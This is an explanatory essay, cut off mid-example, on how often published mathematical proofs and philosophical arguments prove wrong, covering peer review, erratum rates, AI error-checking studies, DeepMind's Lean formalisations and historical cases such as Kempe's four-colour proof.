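# How often accepted proofs and philosophical arguments turn out to be wrong

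## What counts as an accepted proof or argument turning out wrong?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a theorem from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. If the starting points are true and every step follows from what comes before it, the theorem must be true. People outside pure mathematics use the same method when they want a guarantee. Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure, engineers prove that a control program never enters a dangerous state, and philosophers argue from numbered premises to a conclusion. But the people who write and check these arguments can make mistakes, and experts have accepted some that later turned out to be wrong.

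A proof or argument is accepted if it has been published or specialists rely on it, and they know of no objection that they consider fatal. Acceptance therefore depends on specialists' judgment at a given time, and they can accept an incorrect proof or argument for decades.

### Journal proofs and formal proofs

Logicians define proof exactly. In the textbook definition, which *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) gives, a formal proof is a finite list of sentences in an artificial language, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. One such rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A machine can check the list because checking it takes no understanding of the subject.

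The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, describes journal proofs as arguments that mathematicians write for one another. Authors leave out the steps they think routine, often with a phrase such as "it is easy to see that", because a proof with every step written down would be too long to follow. An error may therefore be in a step that the author thought too obvious to write.

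*Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) adopts the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of these omissions. The author may have checked a step and omitted it for brevity, may never have checked it directly, or may have in mind an argument that is not a proof. The three can look the same on the page, and Fallis calls all of them "gaps". In the narrower sense that matters for counting errors, a gap is a step that does not follow from what comes before it, whether or not someone can repair it.

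On what philosophers call the Standard View, a journal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, object that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be useful to mathematicians, and they point to failed proofs that taught the field a great deal. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, emphasise the role of the community, arguing that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read its proof, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. These disputes about what proofs are for and how belief in them grows make less difference to which proofs count as wrong, since Weatherall and Wolfson grant that correct journal proofs can generally be made formal.

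A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them step by step. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The user states the theorem and then gives instructions, called tactics, each of which fills in a chain of small inferences. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks whether each step of the finished proof is valid, so a badly written tactic cannot by itself get a false step through. Formalisation is the translation of a statement or proof into such a language. A misformalisation is a formal statement whose meaning differs from what the original meant. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives the example of an early attempt to formalise a theorem about primes, which used a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied.

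### What refereeing promises

Most journal proofs have never been checked with a proof assistant. Journals rely on refereeing, in which an editor asks another expert to read the paper before publication. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, report that there is usually one referee, who is given a deadline and few other instructions. Mathematicians do not agree on how much the referee should check. Frans and Kosolosky report that eleven editors answered when Geist and colleagues asked about this. Five expected referees to check all the proofs in detail, and six expected them to check some. One of the five added that checking some was good enough in practice.

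Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight publishing employees, and collected about a hundred technical reports by referees. The interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent weeks on one. They read selectively rather than line by line. An experienced referee looks for the places where the difficulty must lie, reads those closely, and passes over what seems plausible. Well-known authors often get a lighter check than unknown ones. All the interviewees held that the author, not the referee, is mainly responsible for correctness.

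A referee's approval means that a competent person found the result believable and saw nothing fatal. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", which seems about right. It is hard to say how much, because the interviews record what editors believe and do not measure how many errors referees catch. The editors said that referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Often the author finds it later. Such mistakes tend to surface when somebody tries to use the theorem, so an error in a paper that nobody uses may go unnoticed indefinitely.

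### From a slip to a false theorem

"The proof was wrong" can mean very different things. The most harmless error is a slip. Suppose an author proves that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b, but prints their sum as 2(a − b) instead of 2(a + b), then concludes that the sum is twice a whole number. Any reader can correct the sign without changing the rest of the proof.

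A repairable gap is more serious. DeDeo and Duede give a toy example, an argument that there is no largest prime number. Suppose there is one, N, and let M be one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime, and it is larger than N, which contradicts the assumption. The gap is in concluding that M is prime, because M could be a product of primes larger than N. With N = 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. One added line repairs the argument by noting that M must have a prime factor and that this factor must be larger than N, which gives the same contradiction.

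Other proofs cannot be repaired, even though the theorem is true. Suppose someone proves that 16/64 equals 1/4 by cancelling the two sixes. The method is invalid, because cancelling the threes in 13/34 would also give 1/4, which is false. A correct proof has to start again by dividing top and bottom by 16. A wrong proof is any proof that its author believed correct but that has a gap or a false step, so strictly the argument about primes is one too, though more of it can be kept.

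A false theorem is a statement that someone has published as proved but that has a counterexample. For example, a paper might claim to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. This counterexample shows that the theorem is false and that the proof contains a mistake, even if nobody has found the mistake.

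False theorems are easier to expose than wrong proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample to find. False theorems also do more damage to anyone who relies on the result. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects cases of mathematical error, makes the same distinction and treats proofs of false statements as the dangerous kind. However, a mathematician who wants to reuse a proof's method has reason to worry about both.

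Whether an error counts as a false theorem or a slip is partly a judgement about what the author meant. "Every prime number is odd" is false if read literally, because 2 is prime. If the author meant primes greater than 2 and used the statement only for those, most mathematicians would call it a slip. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, counts a missing hypothesis of this sort among the small mistakes that mathematicians are used to, and distinguishes it from a theorem that is false as stated.

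### Corrections and base rates

Journals record errors in two main ways. An erratum is a published correction that leaves the paper standing, and a retraction is a published notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Many known errors lead to neither, so counting these notices would not give a reliable error rate. Castillo-Ramirez gives an example from a 2023 paper written with Ramón Ruiz-Medina. Ruiz-Medina noticed that the proof of one theorem misdescribed some of the objects in it, and an AI model later found the same fault independently. The theorem still seems to hold. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mistakes like this are often known only through the folklore of a field. Frans and Kosolosky cite a finding that some journals privately advise authors to post corrections on their own websites. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, so a count of notices would include cases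 that have nothing to do with wrong proofs.

Preprints, which authors make public before any journal has refereed them, need separate treatment when they are withdrawn. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced by an AI model, on unsolved mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three of them were withdrawn because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same construction. These are not accepted proofs that turned out wrong, because no journal had published them and specialists had hardly had time to rely on them. They do show that the size of a mistake is a poor guide to its consequences, since a wrong sign changed nothing in the example of the sum of two even numbers.

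A base rate is how often something happens in a defined class of cases, before considering the details of any particular case. To give a base rate of error in proofs, one has to specify the class of proofs, what counts as an error, and how to look for errors. Papers in leading journals, all refereed papers, and all preprints are different classes, and so are short and long proofs.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a search that shows how much the error rate depends on these choices. Gehrunger and colleagues had an AI model extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv, look for counterexamples, and grade any it found. In the larger of their two samples, about 6% of papers had an error that requires reworking a central claim, while about 64% had a counterexample of some grade, including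 those that depend only on careless wording. Because the method looks for counterexamples to theorems, it misses wrong proofs of true theorems. Referees, later users of a result and proof assistants each miss different kinds of errors. Any error rate therefore counts only the errors that some method found, and the remaining papers may still be wrong.

### How a philosophical argument fails

Philosophers call an argument valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and only soundness guarantees a true conclusion.

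Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, so when a proof fails, one of its steps is usually wrong. But a proof can also be valid and unsound, meaning that its reasoning is correct but a premise is false. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a doctoral student whose own computations were all correct but whose result could not be true, because it relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

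Philosophical arguments depend much more on their premises than mathematical proofs do. An argument can contain an invalid step, as in "Every event has a cause, so some one thing is the cause of every event." The same reasoning would show that someone is everyone's mother, because everyone has a mother. An argument can also be valid but have a false premise. For example, someone might argue, "No action that someone could have predicted is free, and someone could have predicted every human action, so no human action is free." The conclusion follows, but a critic may well reject either premise. Finally, an argument can establish something true that is beside the point. A philosopher who shows that people behave better when they believe in free will, and offers this as a reason to think that they have it, hasn't addressed whether free will exists.

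Logic provides a test for invalid steps if the author has stated all the premises and fixed the meaning of the words. Philosophers seldom have an agreed test for whether a premise is false or a conclusion is irrelevant. For example, no calculation settles whether a predictable action can be free. If a critic points out that a premise has an absurd consequence, a defender can accept the consequence and deny that it is absurd. Relevance depends on what the question was, and philosophers often disagree about that too. A counterexample usually settles the matter in mathematics, but specialists in philosophy may go on disagreeing about whether an objection is fatal, and therefore about whether the argument has turned out to be wrong.

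This matters most when someone offers a proof as a guarantee. Suppose that one in a hundred past proofs of some kind had a false conclusion. A reader who knows nothing else about a new proof of that kind has no good reason to put the chance that its conclusion is false at one in a million, even if the proof, on its own terms, leaves no room for doubt. Independent reconstructions by several specialists or a check by a proof assistant can justify more confidence, but they do so by placing the proof in a class with a better record, so someone has to know what that record is.

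## How often are published proofs found to contain errors?

Nobody has measured how often published proofs are wrong across mathematics. The figures range from under 1%, for papers that received a printed correction, to one third, for papers that an unusually careful reviewer read in one branch of algebra. Since 2025, several people have also used AI models to look for errors in hundreds or thousands of mathematical papers at a time. The models flagged serious problems in 1% to 14% of the papers, depending on the field and on what counts as serious. All these figures conflict less than they seem to, because the people who produced them counted different things and put different amounts of effort into the search.

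### One careful reviewer

George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews of published papers for Mathematical Reviews and reported errors in many of the papers. The computer scientist Lamport (2022) classified these reviews in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*. Lamport counted a paper as erroneous if the review reported a false statement, in a proof or a result, that the author had believed to be true. Misprints and easily corrected mistakes did not count.

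Of the first 51 reviews, 17 reported an error, and in 8 of those 17 papers a stated result was incorrect. Of the 33 later reviews, 11 reported an error, and in 3 of those papers a stated result was incorrect. This brings the totals for all 84 reviews to 28 papers with an error and 11 with an incorrect result. The share of papers with an error was one third in both batches. The share with an incorrect result fell from 16% to 9%, but chance could easily produce that difference in samples this small.

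Lamport and others have confused the two counts. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologised for having said in talks over the previous ten years that about a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. That third includes papers with either an incorrect proof or an incorrect theorem. Bergman's review reported an incorrect result in only 11 of the 84 papers (13%). The other 17 papers in that third had incorrect proofs, and their theorems may or may not be true.

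If the 84 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, the usual 95% interval would be about 24% to 44% for the share with an error and about 7% to 22% for the share with incorrect results. These intervals account only for chance in which papers were sampled. But the papers were not chosen at random, and all were in Bergman's own field, mainly ring theory. They were also not independent, since two of the eight incorrect results in the first batch were incorrect because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. When errors spread between papers in this way, 84 related papers provide less information than 84 unrelated ones, so the real uncertainty is wider than these intervals.

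The classification also requires judgement, because whether a false statement is an error or a misprint depends on what the author believed, which a reader has to guess. Lamport is somewhat reassured by having classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 that reported errors both times. But the second time, Lamport counted one borderline review as reporting no error so that the total would match. This makes the agreement slightly weaker evidence than it looks, as does the fact that the same person made both classifications. The cryptographer Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, adds that Lamport did not list the errors, so a sceptical reader has to redo the whole classification to check any of it.

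Two things could have lowered the count. Bergman may have missed errors, and Lamport's definition requires a false statement, so, read strictly, it excludes any gap where the unsupported step is true.

Lamport knows of no reason to expect a different rate in other fields, but Bernstein thinks such reasons are easy to imagine. In some parts of mathematics, progress comes from combining many existing results, and a proof that does this is unsupported if any one of them is wrong. Authors in one specialty may also be more careless than authors in another. Both points are fair, and they mean that one third is a poor estimate for number theory or geometry, where it could be too high or too low.

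The count is much better evidence against the idea that errors are very rare. Bernstein calculates that if 1% of papers contained an error, the chance of finding 28 or more in a random sample of 84 would be about one in 10³⁴. Bergman's sample was not random, so the calculation does not apply directly. But at a 1% rate, it would take about 2,800 papers to produce 28 with errors, so the editors would have had to send Bergman nearly all the flawed papers from a pool of that size and hardly any of the others.

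### Errata and retractions

Printed corrections are far less common. Bernstein reports that Joseph Grcar, in a 2013 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, found that well under 1% of papers in almost every area of mathematics had received an erratum. That is less than a thirtieth of the rate at which Bergman's reviews reported errors.

Preprints are withdrawn about as rarely. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, drew on a dataset of 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv. arXiv holds more than two million papers, so these make up at most about 0.7%, across all the sciences and all reasons for withdrawal.

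For an error to become an erratum, somebody has to find it, the author has to accept it, and the author and the journal have to publish a notice. Many errors never result in one. Grcar blames a culture that prizes perfection and so discourages mathematicians from discussing mistakes. Grcar also observes that mathematics journals give corrections much less space in their editorial guidelines than journals in other sciences do.

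Bernstein points out that the correction rate might also be low because mathematicians make fewer mistakes. Logic alone can in principle settle whether a complete proof is correct, which is not true of a laboratory result. But Bergman's reviews reported many errors in published papers, which counts against this explanation in at least one field.

Corrections also come late. Bernstein lists three examples from leading journals. Nakamura and Uhlmann withdrew a 1994 *Inventiones Mathematicae* paper in 2003, Alesker withdrew a 1999 *Annals of Mathematics* paper in 2007, and Biss and Farb withdrew a 2006 *Inventiones* paper in 2009. Anyone counting retractions in 2002 would have treated the first two papers as sound.

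A correction to a proof can look like a minor change of wording. The third edition of Katz and Lindell's standard cryptography textbook includes a theorem about a function f. In a short entry in their online errata, they add that f should be computable in polynomial time, meaning roughly that a computer can calculate it reasonably fast. Bernstein checked the proof and found that it does not work without this assumption, so the theorem as printed was unproven.

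An erratum rate can also overstate the rate of serious errors, because some errata correct only minor slips. But the total rate is below 1%, so the overstatement is less than one percentage point.

### What AI checkers flag

An AI model can read thousands of papers without waiting for someone to need their theorems. It flags particular statements or steps that it objects to, and some of these flags are mistaken. A checker's precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real errors that it flags.

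In May 2025, AI models were very poor at finding errors in papers. Son and colleagues assembled SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and ran ten models on it. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched one of them. The scoring was strict, since any flag outside the list counted as false, but nobody could have estimated an error rate with a checker this inaccurate.

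Checkers improved quickly. Later in 2025, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al.) applied a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to 2,500 randomly sampled papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The checker first searched for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid steps. In a second pass, it discarded flags that did not hold up and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they might change a result or mislead a reader. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and a potentially substantive one in 23.8% of those from ICLR, 30.8% from NeurIPS and 36.0% from TMLR.

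These figures are not error rates for proofs, because AI papers contain much besides proofs. Just over half of the flags concerned mathematics or formulas. Others concerned wrong cross-references or faulty tables, and one paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. But some of the mistakes were wrong proofs. A 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs claimed that its method never assigns the same final value to two different graphs. The proof assumed that if two graphs received the same value, they would have the same end nodes. It follows only that their end nodes carry the same numbers, which different nodes can also do.

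The study is more useful for the way Bianchi and colleagues tested their checker, since few audits of mathematics report even this much about their accuracy. They examined by hand all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag, and judged 263 to be real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. To measure sensitivity, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the people who judged the flags had also built the checker.

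*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) has the largest collection of flagged-error rates by mathematical field. With help from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, Rivin built an automated system that works out its own proofs and compares them with those in a paper. According to the text dated 14 November 2025, the system flagged errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis and 6.1% of 3,720 on category theory. In smaller, partial samples, it flagged errors in 3.6% of 446 papers in geometric topology and 13.6% of 403 in history and overview, a category that includes translations of old works.

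Rivin reports no sample of flags that a person checked, so the precision is unknown. The verdicts on individual papers give reason for caution. The system flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, and in four of them the verdict was that both Euler and the model were wrong. In one of these four, Euler made a claim about which infinite sums of powers of x have a finite expression. The system offered a counterexample, the sum with exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which does equal (1 + x)/(1 − x³). But it then said the gaps between these exponents were unbounded, when they alternate between 1 and 2.

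Rivin also does not make clear what counts as an error. One of the seven Euler papers is listed only because the system found it incomplete. In category theory, however, 29% of verdicts were "paper-incomplete", far more than the 6.1% of papers with errors, so incompleteness usually cannot have counted. The figures are also inconsistent. Rivin gives the number of papers as both 37,000 and 65,000, while the five fields add up to 48,996, and the discussion still gives category theory an error rate of 0%. Rivin suggests that category theory may be easier for automated analysis. If so, differences between fields partly measure how well the system handles each field, and they are not a reliable ranking of how careful the mathematicians are.

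In a study for MathArena, a group that tests AI models on mathematics, Gehrunger and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for explicit counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers, because a reported error is easier to trust when readers can check it. After a verification step, each counterexample received a grade. According to Proofs and Prompts, the model found no counterexample for 35.67% of the 656 papers, which were posted from January 2025 to July 2026. In 27.9%, the author's meaning was clear but the wording left a literal exception. Another 30.49% had an error with a simple repair, and 5.95%, or 39 papers, had a major error, one that forces the author to rework a central claim.

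Only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.46%) had major errors. With so few cases the exact rate is uncertain, but the fall from 5.95% is probably real. At the earlier rate, about eight of the papers would be expected to have major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 1%. The share of papers with errors that have a simple repair also fell by about half, to 16.06%.

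Gehrunger thinks that some authors had probably run their own AI check and corrected what it found before posting, which would mean the later papers really are better. But more than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger adds that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that a model wrote. If so, part of the fall comes from errors going undetected more often.

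Castillo-Ramirez used AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers. The model flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. Some were counterexamples to stated theorems, which a person can check quickly. The sample is small, and Castillo-Ramirez chose the papers out of interest. One of the papers was Castillo-Ramirez's 2023 paper with Ruiz-Medina, which the two already knew contained a mistake. Five correct flags out of five also don't establish high precision, because a checker whose flags were right only 60% of the time would get all five right about once in thirteen tries. Castillo-Ramirez adds that nobody knows how many mistakes the model missed in the other papers.

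### DeepMind's formalised papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released the largest collection so far, which it made by using its Gemini 4 model to formalise papers in Lean. In *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, Noles counts 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science, 94% of them from 2020 or later. Of all these papers, 1,109 (4.0%) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% in mathematics and 5.9% in computer science.

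Lean's kernel has checked the formal proofs in the collection, so any formal statement disproved in it is false, but that statement may not match what the paper stated. Google DeepMind's project page, *Formal Papers*, describes the match between formal statements and papers as experimental and in need of human verification. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that DeepMind also warns that a mismatch does not show that the original paper is mistaken. According to labels in the files, AI agents reviewed the translations and nobody has yet contacted the papers' authors.

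A sound paper can end up with a refuted result in several ways. The Czech news writer miho, in *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, mentions a faulty translation into Lean, an overlooked condition, and the use of an older version of the paper. Conventions that specialists leave unstated could also cause this. If computer scientists leave more unstated than mathematicians do, that would explain some of the difference between 5.9% and 2.1%.

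Some of the flags look serious. miho describes one against a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* on ergodic theorems, which concern long-run averages. The paper claims that certain averages approach 1, but in the counterexample their real part stays at one half. The disputed claim appears in both the preprint and the published version. The model proposed a repair for this problem and found several others that it could not repair. Another flag concerns a paper at ICALP 2026, a refereed computer science conference. The paper claims that adding a rule to a proof system makes the system more powerful, but according to the model, the new rule already follows from the old ones.

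By miho's count, about 75% of the papers have remarks about differences in wording or other smaller reservations, close to the 64% of papers in which the MathArena study found a counterexample of some grade. The categories differ, but in both projects most papers, read literally, state something slightly different from what can be proved, and only a few per cent have a main result flagged.

### From flags to errors

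The flagged rate is equal to the true error rate only if the checker's mistakes happen to cancel out. The correction for this is the one used for imperfect medical tests. Let p be the true share of papers with an error, and r the share that the checker flags. Sensitivity now means the share of papers with an error that the checker flags, and specificity means the share of papers without an error that it leaves unflagged. The flagged papers are the bad papers it catches plus the good papers it wrongly accuses:

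r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The checker flagged major errors in 5.95% of papers in the larger MathArena sample. If it had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, figures chosen only for illustration, the true share of papers with major errors would be p = (0.0595 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0395 / 0.58, or about 6.8%. In a thousand papers, 68 would have a major error, and the checker would flag 41 of them. It would also flag 19 of the 932 papers without one, so about a third of its 60 flags would be false.

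The answer depends heavily on the sensitivity and specificity. The table applies the formula to the same flagged rate of 5.95%, using assumed values for both.

| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 95% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

Specificity matters so much because most papers do not have a major error, so even a low false positive rate produces many flags. If specificity were below about 94%, false positives alone would account for more than the 5.95% and the formula would give a negative number. Specificity is probably near the top of the range for a method that has to produce a counterexample and verify it. Sensitivity is harder to guess, because the 60% that Bianchi and colleagues measured was for individual planted mistakes, with an older model and a different kind of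 paper.

MathArena's 5.95% should be compared with the 13% of papers in Lamport's count that had incorrect results, not with the one third that also includes wrong proofs. If MathArena's method raised no false alarms and caught about 45% of papers with incorrect results, its 5.95% would imply a true rate of about 13%. The two figures are compatible, though unrefereed preprints from all over mathematics may well differ from the papers Bergman reviewed.

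Precision cannot replace specificity in the formula, because precision depends on how common errors are among the papers searched. When somebody has checked the flagged papers by hand, dividing the share of papers with a confirmed error by sensitivity gives the estimate directly. For instance, if Castillo-Ramirez's "few dozen" were 36 papers, the five confirmed cases would be 14% of them, and an assumed sensitivity of 60% would raise the estimate to 23%. Checking only the flagged papers takes far less work than checking every paper, but neither Rivin nor DeepMind has published a hand-checked sample of flags.

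### Measuring the rate properly

The next table sets the estimates side by side.

| Source | Papers | What counts as an error | Share | Check on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 papers, mainly ring theory | Serious false statement in a proof or result | 33% | One expert reviewer |
| Lamport | The same 84 | Incorrect result | 13% | One expert reviewer |
| Grcar, as reported by Bernstein | Mathematics papers, by area | Published erratum | Well under 1% in almost every area | Published notice |
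| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen published papers | Mistake flagged by AI | 5 papers | All five confirmed by hand |
| Rivin | 48,996 arXiv papers in five fields | Error flagged by AI | 3.6% to 13.6% by field | No hand-checked sample |
| Proofs and Prompts | 656 arXiv papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | Counterexample that forces rework of a central claim | 5.95% | Verification step before grading |
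| Proofs and Prompts | 137 arXiv papers, August and September 2026 | The same | 1.46% | The same |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 AI papers | Potentially substantive mistake of any kind | 23.8% to 36.0% by venue | 83.2% of 316 flags confirmed by hand |
| Noles, on DeepMind's collection | 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science | Key result refuted in Lean | 4.0% | Translations not verified by people |

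Most of this evidence is consistent with a rate of between a few per cent and 15% for main results that are false or seriously defective. The only direct figure for wrong proofs of every kind, including wrong proofs of true theorems, is Lamport's one third, which comes from a single field. No row combines a random sample of mathematics papers with a reliable verdict on each.

In Bernstein's view, the existing evidence rules out neither an error rate below 1% nor one above 50%. To narrow this range, Bernstein proposes drawing 100 papers at random from a defined pool and publicly settling whether each is correct. A paper counts as correct once there is a computer-checked version of its proofs, and as wrong once there is a counterexample to a claim or a step. Another careful reading would not be enough to show that a paper is correct, because a more detailed version of a proof can repeat the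 original mistake. If a checker finds a proof unconvincing, that does not show it is wrong, because the checker may not have understood it.

The method still works if some cases stay unresolved. Suppose that 30 of the 100 papers turned out to be wrong and 60 correct, and that neither treatment settled the other 10. The share of wrong papers in the sample would be between 30% and 40%. With sampling error included, the rate in the whole pool would probably be between about 22% and 50%. That range is wide, but it clearly excludes 1%, and readers could check the evidence themselves.

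Bernstein's first trial sampled papers about algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems, posted in 2024 on the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Anyone can reproduce the sample, because a standard number-theory program generates the same sequence of paper numbers every time. Bernstein skips papers by recent co-authors to avoid a conflict of interest. The first paper drawn analyses a method of breaking code-based cryptography, and Bernstein presents it as an example of an analysis that is labelled a proof but rests on unproved assumptions.

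Bernstein's definition of error is stricter than Lamport's. It counts a paper as erroneous if the analysis of an algorithm contains a single false claim, even one that is easy to repair. Bernstein argues that people who rely on a theorem need it to be true as stated, and that deciding which errors are serious is subjective. The definition also saves labour, since a checker can stop at the first counterexample. But the resulting error rate would be higher than the rate of false main theorems, perhaps several times higher if the MathArena grades are any guide, and readers could learn little from it about how much damage the errors do. Identifying which of the erroneous papers have false main theorems would require checking those papers a second time.

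Labour was the main obstacle when Bernstein wrote in February 2025. Computer-checked proofs for four of Bernstein's own papers had taken a few weeks each, and Bernstein planned to start with 6 papers and expand to 12, 25, 50 and finally 100. Less than two years later, DeepMind's collection contained nearly 28,000 machine-written formalisations. Writing formal proofs therefore takes much less human labour now. Specialists would still have the smaller job of taking a random sample of papers, both flagged and unflagged, and comparing each formal statement with what the author wrote.

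## How do wrong proofs get accepted, and how long do they last?

Some wrong proofs are found out within months of their announcement, while others stay accepted for decades. Referees rarely check every line, so errors get into print. More surprisingly, some remain unnoticed after specialists have read the papers, lectured on them and built on their results. In the best-documented cases, a step looked so natural that nobody tested it, or people reused a theorem without rereading its proof. Sometimes mathematicians knew of a counterexample but did not believe it, or stopped looking for counterexamples because they thought the problem was solved.

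### Steps that look obvious

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the false step in 1890. Brent (2021) notes in *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* that a different proof by Peter Tait, from 1880, also stood for 11 years.

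Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then looked for a colour for the missing region. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could take the fourth. If they used all four, he recoloured part of the map to free one.

The proof is correct for a missing region with four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. The regions that can be reached from the red neighbour through red and blue regions alone form a chain with it. Swapping red and blue throughout this chain leaves a valid colouring, because every other coloured region next to the chain is green or yellow. If the chain does not contain the blue neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour blue, and the missing region can be red. If it does, the chain and the missing region form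 a ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow regions that starts at the green neighbour cannot cross this ring, so swapping its colours turns the green neighbour yellow, and the missing region can be green.

The trouble comes with five neighbours. Call them A, B, C, D and E in order, and suppose that they are red, blue, green, blue and yellow. If the green-yellow chain from C does not reach E, or the green-red chain from C does not reach A, a single swap frees green. So suppose that both chains reach their targets. Kempe then argued as follows:

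- The green-yellow chain from C to E forms a ring with the missing region. D is on one side of the ring, and A and B are on the other. The red-blue chain from D therefore cannot reach A, and swapping its colours turns D red.
- The green-red chain from C to A forms another ring, with B on one side and D and E on the other. The blue-yellow chain from B therefore cannot reach E, and swapping its colours turns B yellow.
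- After both swaps no neighbour is blue, so the missing region can be blue.

Either swap is safe on its own, but Kempe needed both. The two rings can cross at a green region, and then the chain from D may include some of the red regions in the ring around B. The first swap turns those regions blue and breaks the ring. The blue-yellow chain from B can now pass through the break and reach E. If it does, the second swap turns E blue while it turns B yellow, so blue is still in use. A reader who checked the swaps one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer that checked 1,834 configurations.

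Max Dehn made a similar mistake in 1910 in his proof of a statement about surfaces in three-dimensional space. Dehn's lemma says that if a loop is the edge of a disc that passes through itself only away from the edge, then the loop is also the edge of a disc that does not pass through itself. Dehn tried to cut the disc where it crosses itself and rejoin the pieces so that they no longer cross. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found that the argument did not cover every way the disc can cross itself. The lemma is true, but nobody proved it until 1957, when Christos Papakyriakopoulos used a different method.

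A wrong argument can also go unnoticed because its conclusion is correct. Isaac Newton solved a problem in probability twice, once by counting cases and once by a more general argument. The general argument was wrong, but it gave the same answer as the count, which was correct. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the historian Stephen Stigler, who says that readers missed the mistake for more than 250 years.

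### Theorems that people reuse

Once a theorem is published, other mathematicians cite it, and few of them reread the proof. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about infinite sequences of algebraic objects, each with a map to the one before. A quantity called lim¹ measures one way that taking the limit of such a sequence can go wrong. For ordinary commutative groups, lim¹ is zero if the part of each group that later groups map onto eventually stops shrinking. Roos claimed the same was true in a much more general setting. Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample in 2002, 41 years later. Neeman, quoted in Bernstein's *Proof errors*, a list of mistakes in published proofs, describes Roos's result as one "that many people since have known and used".

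The false step is easier to see in a three-page paper by Irvine Noel Baker from 1970. Baker studied functions such as eᶻ + z, which are smooth on the whole complex plane and are not polynomials. A region is completely invariant if it consists of exactly the points that the function sends into it. Baker claimed that no such function has two separate completely invariant regions.

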